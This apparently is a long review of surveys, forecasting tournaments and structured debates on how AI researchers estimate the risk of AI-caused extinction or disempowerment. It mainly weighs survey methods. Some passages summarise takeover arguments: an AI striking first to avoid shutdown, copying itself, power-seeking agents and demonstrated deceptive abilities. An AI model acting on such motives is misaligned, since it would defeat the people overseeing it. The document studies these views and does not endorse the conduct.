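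Agreeing on procedures could still help. Chan and colleagues list what they would need to know to estimate *r* properly, including how companies divide their spending between human researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research. Researchers who disagree about *r* could jointly ask for those figures. The surveys before and after a debate would be cheaper and, unlike a letter, would also record who disagreed.

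## What surveys of AI researchers show

Unlike most organisers of open letters, survey organisers can report how many people they asked and how many replied, and they collect low estimates as well as high ones. Their results can show whether a forecast was consensus or contested, but only among the people who replied and only for the question as worded. Most disagreements about surveys of AI researchers concern one of these two limits.

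### Polls before the large surveys

In 1972, Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it, and he published the results in *Nature* the following year. When he asked how soon computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human, few chose less than 20 years, and the rest divided fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer. He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

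AI researchers hardly discussed this forecast in print, but they were divided on it when polled. The poll is weak evidence of considered opinion, because "substantial" has no number or date attached and respondents could answer without having thought about the matter before. Still, it refutes the claim that nobody in the field took the danger seriously in the 1970s.

In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a more ambitious poll. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is easier to reach than the every-task definition in later surveys. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040. Respondents then assumed that such machines would exist and divided 100% among five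 long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average for that outcome was about 18%, but the groups differed widely:

| Group | Replies | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
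| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |

The overall average therefore depends on how many people of each kind Müller and Bostrom invited. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, made this objection in 2016, noting that only 29 of the 170 replies came from the most cited authors. He surveyed the 193 Fellows of the AAAI, who are elected for distinguished work, and 80 (41%) replied. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when it would arrive. None of them expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never". *MIT Technology Review* ran his article under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think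 Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity".

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell correctly replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Fellows who expected it in forty years would have ticked the same box whether they thought it would kill everyone or looked forward to it. Etzioni's figures also don't conflict much with the earlier poll, in which the most cited authors gave 2050 as their median date for machines that merely match people. In 2016, that was also more than 25 years away.

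By the 90% threshold, the Fellows who replied agreed that superintelligence would not arrive before 2041. By the 20% threshold, they disagreed about whether it would ever arrive, with 75% expecting it to and 25% saying it never would. Etzioni did not collect opinions on harm.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, runs the longest series of these surveys. It collected answers in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and published the results of the last round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Grace's team writes to every author it can reach who published in the chosen venues during a given year, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 they have been five conferences and a journal. The questions have stayed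 nearly the same, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records, so the rounds are comparable.

The respondents estimate when AI will manage particular tasks (39 in 2023, according to TIME's *Katja Grace*) and when it will reach HLMI. For HLMI, they must consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that nothing badly disrupts science. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this "a very high bar". Each person gives either probabilities for several dates or dates for several probabilities. Grace's team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

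Grace's team asks about catastrophe in two ways. One question has the same form as Müller and Bostrom's, with five outcomes ending in "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each person is randomly given one of three versions. The first covers future AI advances of any kind, the second specifies human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third sets a limit of 100 years.

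| Answers collected | People analysed | Response rate | Median answer on extinction or disempowerment (general version) | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | No such question; 5% for "extremely bad" | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

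The Hungarian news site Portfolio published the fullest press account of the December 2024 round, though it gives 2059 as the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from the 2022 round, a year earlier than Grace's team did. Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after they removed people invited by mistake. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024, a drop of 27 years over an eight-year period.

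Researchers' answers varied very widely around the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes the 2023 answers to the general question, which 1,321 researchers received. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. So at least one researcher in twenty answered zero, and about as many put the chance at 70% or more.

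Between 2023 and 2024 the median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median is often 5% or 10% and can jump from one to the other when a few answers change. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered one of the three versions of the question gave at least 10%. If about two dozen of them had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have fallen below 10%. The change is better described as researchers becoming somewhat more worried than as researchers thinking the danger has doubled.

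*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave the five outcomes, from best to worst, median probabilities of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%, because the median for each outcome can come from a different person. Quoting the 5% as part of a typical researcher's complete view may therefore describe a view that no respondent held.

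The same 2016 respondents rated how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Of the respondents, 12% said quite likely, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. The forecast was highly disputed. Ten years later, Hinton remarked that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to accept it.

### Two dates for what looks like one event

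Survey respondents predict that full automation of labour will become possible decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In December 2024 they put HLMI in 2042 and full automation in 2098, a gap of 56 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports dates that were 69 years apart in 2023 and 104 years apart in 2022. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and full automation should be possible no later than HLMI.

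Portfolio reports that Grace's team can't fully explain the gap, though differences in definition and wording probably contribute. One likely reason is that "every task" is abstract, while "occupation" makes people think of specific jobs, such as surgeon, priest or kindergarten teacher, and then of one that seems especially hard to hand over to machines. Respondents may also consider what society would let machines do, despite the instruction to consider only what machines could do. Most of the gap is a framing effect, and it is larger than any change of opinion between two rounds of the survey. People can therefore cite the same survey to show that experts expect human-level AI soon (2042) or that they don't (2098).

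In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers. He recommends four changes and rates the importance of each and his confidence that it is an improvement. He is very confident that reports should show the range of individual answers, and moderately confident that they should combine the HLMI and full-automation answers into one forecast. Both changes would greatly affect how readers understand the results. Taking the median of people's curves instead of averaging them moves the dates a lot, but he has very low confidence that it is better. He feels sure that fitting more flexible curves is an improvement, but it makes almost no difference.

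In the 2016 data, the forecast for full automation differs by 20 years depending on how analysts combine the answers. Averaging the curves puts it 120 years away, while the median of the individual answers is 100 years, and neither method is wrong.

Combining the HLMI and full automation forecasts into one date is more debatable than showing the range. Pooling makes sense if the two questions measure the same belief with different errors. But if some respondents really meant different things by them, the pooled date would describe an event that none of those respondents had in mind. Miller's condition is that people who agree must mean the same thing by their terms, and here even one person's answers don't meet it.

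### Who answered, and what the question did to them

After the 2023 results appeared, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' complaint that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. They connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that makes preventing AI catastrophe a high priority, and argued that such speculation draws attention away from discrimination, loss of privacy and labour rights violations. Tim van Erven, one of the researchers surveyed, regretted taking part.

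Grace replied to this and other criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. Her main concern is non-response bias, the distortion that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. If people who fear AI are keener to fill in a survey about it, the result will exaggerate the field's fear. She offers several pieces of evidence against a large effect:

- The invitation in 2023 described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Her team wrote to people individually and paid them.
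- Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few left in disgust when they saw the word "extinction". Even if the missing people were exactly the least worried ones, the median would still be 5%.
- Only 10.3% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough ceiling on the share of safety researchers.
- People who had given the subject little or very little thought gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.

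The last of these is the most persuasive, because someone who can't remember thinking about a topic is unlikely to have joined the survey out of passion for it. It answers the suspicion that activists produced the 5%, but it doesn't show what the 85% who never replied think, and the evidence about them is mixed. Women answered at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also answered less often, and they gave higher estimates of the risk.

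*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a different selection effect, in which researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve may be overrepresented. That would make the dates too early but would not necessarily make the harm estimates too high. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which Grace draws her list. The engineers whose warnings dominated the news in September 2026 are therefore mostly absent from the survey that reporters quoted alongside their warnings.

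Because the response rate was 10%, it is safest to read the results as a count of respondents. About 760 people who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of extinction or a comparable disempowerment at 10% or more, and about 730 put it lower. The 760 are less than 4% of the addresses on the list, similar to the share of laboratory staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but Grace's team also counted the people who gave lower estimates.

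The complaint about wording is stronger than the complaint about bias. Grace discusses a 2023 experiment in which the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and his colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates were nearly a million times lower than those from people who answered in ordinary percentages. If the same held for AI researchers, an answer of 5% might be little more than the smallest number that comes to mind when someone asks for a percentage.

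Grace doubts that it holds. She knows of only one case in which the effect has appeared, and she argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels they must write a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that people who have thought a lot about such machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas careful thought should lower the numbers if the large ones came only from clumsiness. Her argument works well against the idea that most of the 5% answers are botched attempts at tiny numbers, but it does less to show that a typical respondent has any stable number in mind, which the lightning experiment puts in question.

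She also concedes that respondents gave one figure for extinction and severe disempowerment together, and that some of their written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction. The share of the 10% that represents extinction is unknown and may be small, so Scher's "kills us all" is misleading.

Grace also argues that such guesses are worth collecting. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true, but even a rough survey can refute it. She regards the exact numbers as rough estimates, better used to prompt more careful study than to set policy. Her view on this point is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

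### Three per cent and ten per cent

The most serious challenge to the AI Impacts series comes from a larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). It collected answers in June and July 2024, about six months before Grace's latest round. Its co-authors include Jack Stilgoe, who had complained about regulating for a "future fantasy". The team gathered the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers online since 2020, invited a random 99,516 of them, and analysed 4,260 replies.

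O'Donovan's team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, and no worry dominated. Malicious use accounted for 10.6%, misuse for 9.9%, misinformation for 8.8% and job losses for 7.1%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, less than hype at 5.1%. In a separate question, 87% of respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and 9% said the risks were greater.

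O'Donovan and colleagues say that the AI Impacts questions treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about the diversity and uncertainty of their views. The criticism applies to the way reporters use the median, but not to the full set of answers, which vary widely, from 0% to 100%.

The 3% and 10% figures measure different things. Grace's respondents estimated how likely an outcome is, while O'Donovan's respondents had space to name only their greatest worry. Somebody who gives extinction a 10% chance can sincerely write "fake news" because they already see it every day. Since O'Donovan's question allowed only one worry, a danger that everyone ranked second would score zero.

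The December 2024 round supports this explanation. Portfolio reports that 83% of Grace's respondents felt substantial or extreme concern that AI would help spread false information, such as deepfakes, over the next thirty years, and 77% felt it about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% felt it about powerful AI with badly set goals, even though the respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%.

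O'Donovan's team counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these five categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could belong to several. "Only 3%" is therefore accurate for answers about extinction or takeover but too low for answers about losing control of AI more broadly.

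The two teams also disagree about the quality of each other's samples. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who began the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, counting only the people O'Donovan's team analysed. By that measure, Grace's own latest survey had a response rate of 8%. Grace paid respondents, while O'Donovan's team did not. O'Donovan's list is also broader, including scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it.

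If someone really believed there was a one in ten chance of humanity's ruin within their children's lifetimes, it would be strange for them to worry more about hype. Some respondents may have been thinking of a distant future, since the general version of Grace's question has no date. Others may have produced a number on request and then forgotten it. In Grace's survey, people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% as everyone else. This rules out one kind of bias, but it also suggests that many of the survey's numbers come from people who hadn't examined the question.

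In O'Donovan's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Only 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Expecting artificial general intelligence may make researchers more likely to examine the risk.

### Other groups, other numbers

Estimates of AI risk depend most on who is surveyed. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their mean was 34% and their median was 25%, two and a half times the median among conference authors, although the question put to the conference authors had no deadline. The safety leaders had chosen their careers because of this danger, and some had studied it for years, so the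 gap could come from knowledge, selection or both.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports still higher estimates from the audience at a public event at Harvard University, who answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. People who attend an evening talk about extinction are not typical. The organisers had also changed the question to refer to "unimpeded" AI advances, and they asked people to choose from ranges instead of filling in a blank.

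Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews in 2026 with twelve current and former staff of the leading laboratories. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade's staff acknowledge that they recruited through their own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are useful for learning what such people think and why, but they can't establish what laboratory staff in general believe.

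Field found that the people least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned, while Grace found that people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability as respondents overall. These findings are compatible because Field tested knowledge of particular ideas and counted agreement with statements about risk, while Grace asked people how much they had thought about the topic and then asked for a probability. The participants from one safety fellowship in Field's sample could also account for most of his pattern by themselves.

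Estimates depend as much on how the event is defined as on who is asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 international experts, who rated 24 risks late in 2025. If development carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a better than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study counts a loss of more than 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, which helps explain why its results sound much more alarming than anything from AI Impacts. Even with practical safeguards, the experts put five risks above 10%, including cyberattacks and weapons, unemployment and inequality, and environmental harm. Most of these five don't require anyone to lose control of an AI system.

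The newest poll, and the weakest, is by the technology site Cybernews, which questioned 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, at the height of the news coverage. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Some 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not plausible at all. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The poll is too small, and "a major risk" too vague, to show whether opinion has changed since December 2024.

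### Two tests of agreement

The December 2024 answers are the best available for applying the 90% and 20% thresholds, though they are almost two years old. Hanania's quartiles, in the first row of the table, almost certainly come from the same round, since the medians match.

| Statement | Share who accept it | Share who don't | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of extinction or disempowerment is above 1% | About 75% | About 25% | Disputed |
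| It is at least 10% | 51% | 49% | Disputed |
| It is at least 25% | 26% | 74% | Disputed |
| AI-safety research deserves more effort than it gets | 72% | 28% | Disputed |

Researchers disagree about whether the risk is above 1%, 10% or 25%, and they split almost evenly on 10%. They might agree more on statements at the extremes. In 2023, about 95% of answers to the general question were at or below 70%, so that round at least showed that only a minority considered doom nearly certain.

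Safety research gets the same verdict under the strict rule, but the disagreement is of a different kind. Researchers who put the risk at 0.1% and at 30% contradict each other, whereas the 28% includes everyone who thinks present spending on safety is about right, which isn't opposition to safety research. If fewer than one in ten researchers want less of it, then "safety research should not shrink" is settled. Under the looser 70% rule that many medical panels use, the statement in the table already passes, but so does the statement that the risk is below 25%.

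Support for safety research has also grown. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority, against 47% in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The 72% in 2024 may understate the growth in support, because respondents were comparing the ideal with the present, and there was much more safety research in 2024 than in 2016. However, the 2021 survey described safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", which a researcher can want for better products without considering extinction.

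Most AI researchers want more safety work, but that doesn't mean most want AI development to slow down. Grace's respondents picked the pace of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year.

### Agreement among machines

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put the general AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. He ran each model five times at every available setting for how long it reasons before answering, and collected a probability, a 90% interval, a main cause and a short explanation.

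The models' answers varied little, with a median of 10.0%, a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average, was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 among the researchers who answered in 2023. In 88% of answers, the main cause was loss of control over AI. By the 90% rule, the models' answers settle that the risk is above 1% and below 25%, two of the statements that human researchers dispute.

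The models agree where the surveyed researchers did not, but Kauk concludes that their estimates are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Developers train the models on overlapping collections of text, which include earlier expert polls, and then adjust the models' behaviour with similar methods. Kauk found references to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of the models' explanations. The estimates don't simply repeat the 2023 survey results, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, though 10% is a common figure in public discussion.

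A large number of answers is less informative when they draw on the same sources. Suppose that *n* estimates are equally prone to error and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging them removes as much error as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) unrelated estimates. For 241 models, that is about 2 if the correlation is 0.5, and less than 10 even if it is only 0.1. Nobody knows the true correlation, but a dozen models from one company are hardly independent of one another. The formula applies to people too, since researchers read the same headlines and some have seen the earlier surveys.

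Two patterns in Kauk's data are harder to explain as simple copying. Models that cost more to use, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the intervals. Kauk suggests that more capable systems may draw partly on some knowledge of their own abilities, but says that his results only fit this idea and don't show it. Newer models also agree with one another more closely than older ones do, which shared training text would explain just as well.

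He proposes training a model without the published estimates and checking whether its answer is still near 10%, which could help distinguish between the explanations. Until someone does that, a person who asks a chatbot how likely AI is to end humanity will probably get an answer that sounds like the settled view of the field, and may repeat it in a later survey.

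## What happens when experts who disagree argue it out

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey did not have to defend their answers to anyone who disagreed. If two researchers who answered 1% and 30% had talked for an hour, they might have found that one had misread the question or had never encountered the other's main argument. Or they might have understood each other and still disagreed. Survey answers alone can't distinguish these cases. Several research groups have tried to do so by rewarding opponents for persuading each other, showing them each other's reasons, or examining their arguments premise by premise.

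### A tournament with prizes for good reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. She has probably swapped the two figures.

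Over four stages, participants worked in teams and revised their forecasts and reasons. Each team summarised its main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good written reasons.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave their own estimate and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores. This rewarded people for understanding those they disagreed with. An expert who believed the risk was 10%, for example, could score well by correctly predicting that superforecasters would say 0.4%.

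The final medians were these:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

After four months of argument, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by 2030 was 200 times as high. These final figures don't show how far each group had moved, but the two groups ended far apart.

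According to the teams' summaries, sceptics thought the logistics of killing everyone would be too difficult even for an advanced AI, since millions of people live in remote places and it would gain little by reaching them. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. Their opponents replied that people would hand over control because it was efficient, that an AI might strike first to avoid being switched off, and that it would need to succeed only once.

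Some of the disagreement was about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among superforecasters who replied, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the experts, of whom only about 20 replied, it rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' median was 3% and the experts' was 7%. The experts' median for 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' without the AGI assumption and six times with it. For 2200, with the assumption, it was a little over twice as high.

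The people who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. This is weak evidence for the sceptics, because the top fifth was only five people and nobody has established that reciprocal scores predict accuracy over decades. The superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers, and as Hadshar points out, they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

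When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides work together to find out exactly what divides them. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, from 2024, describes the project. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants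 read, forecast, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

The forecasters were estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The institute defined that as human extinction, or a collapse in which either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. This is narrower than many uses of P(doom), because a large and comfortable population living permanently under AI rule wouldn't count. Ryan Greenblatt, a reader who commented on the results, objected to the report's focus on extinction. He thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, though his probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's.

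The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. But three of the six concerned forecasters who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, which was news rather than an argument from the sceptics.

The institute tested four explanations for the gap and found moderate evidence against one of them, that the participants were careless, badly chosen or talking past each other. Unlike many survey respondents, the participants had considered the question for weeks, putting in at least 25 hours each, and in follow-up surveys each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides' medians still finished more than a hundredfold apart, which is the strongest evidence that the extinction forecast is disputed on substance.

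The debate is evidence about the disagreement, but it can't show what share of AI researchers would join each side, because the institute picked these 22 people for disagreeing strongly. Their failure to converge also doesn't show that either side was following the evidence. The institute itself wonders how much of belief comes from explicit argument, how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and how much from motives unrelated to truth.

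Another explanation was that the two sides expected different things in the next few years. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate, and preferred those that would be settled by 2030. In the institute's example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. If the event happened, the participant's risk estimate would fall to 6.2%, and if it didn't, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). It has to be, because anyone who expected the answer to lower their estimate on average should already have a lower estimate.

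A crux can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides give its possible answers different probabilities, so that the answer surprises one side more than the other. The best crux the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself unaided and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years of progress without one would reassure the concerned participants. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

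The two sides mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes for both. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a strong crux for both sides. The institute thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new information, though deference to friends would have the same effect.

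The explanation with the most support was that the two groups differ about the long run:

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

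The very bad outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in life satisfaction. The groups nearly agree on the capability forecast for 2100 and are fairly close on harm over 1,000 years. They disagree about how quickly and by what route AI capability would lead to harm, including how soon AI will far surpass people in everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The sceptics' 1,000-year figures are not reassuring. One sceptic wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance of losing most of humanity and a 25% chance.

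The last explanation was that the two sides have different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also differed over how far to trust arguments with many steps.

An estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which Hadshar cites, shows how small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the result. He multiplied four probabilities: that people will be able to build powerful AI agents affordably (65%), that they will have strong incentives to do so (80%), that making these agents safe will be much harder than making ones that only look safe enough to deploy (40%), and that some will then seek power and cause great damage (65%). The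 product is about 14%. Someone 10 points more pessimistic at every step gets 25%, and someone 10 points more optimistic gets 6%.

Small differences of that kind produce a fourfold gap. To reach the roughly 170-fold gap between 0.12% and 20%, two people would have to differ by a factor of about 3.6 at each of four steps. It seems more likely that many sceptics treated the chain as weak evidence and started instead from how rarely anything like extinction happens.

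### Three rounds by questionnaire

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts exchanged reasons without meeting. Participants came through direct invitations, colleagues and professional networks, and a self-nomination form. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks they knew about. In October, and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

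To rate severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts also rated, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible those groups are for dealing with it. The organisers declared consensus on these two questions if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it.

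The experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. When the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings passed the test for agreement, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". They largely agreed that users and the public are the most exposed, and that companies developing general-purpose AI bear the main responsibility. Some of this agreement may come from the scale, since everyone who thinks the answer is "very high" has to tick the same box.

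The organisers didn't test for consensus on severity, because each expert had given a full probability distribution. The averages clustered around "substantial" harm, but experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed more about misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's), dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. In the comments on misalignment, some experts called deceptive abilities well demonstrated, while one argued that any harm would come from human values imprinted on a model rather than from the model's own goals. On average, the experts gave misalignment a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 9% with practical safeguards. These figures can't be compared with the tournament's, because the study's threshold for a catastrophe is far lower.

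The organisers report the final ratings but not how they changed since September, so it is unclear whether the experts came to agree during the process or mostly agreed from the start. In later rounds, the organisers also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saves time but makes it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve what their method couldn't, but the 2023 project gives little reason to expect that.

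### The laboratory and the university

The institute had to bring the sceptics and the concerned together, and researchers with opposing views may seldom meet otherwise. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They asked each researcher whether AI would automate AI research, what would stop it, and what evidence would change their mind.

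Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a continuous route to automating AI research through better coding tools, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One professor, though, said he saw no obstacle to automating what a doctoral student does. Many in both groups expected AI to be better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, arguing that even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

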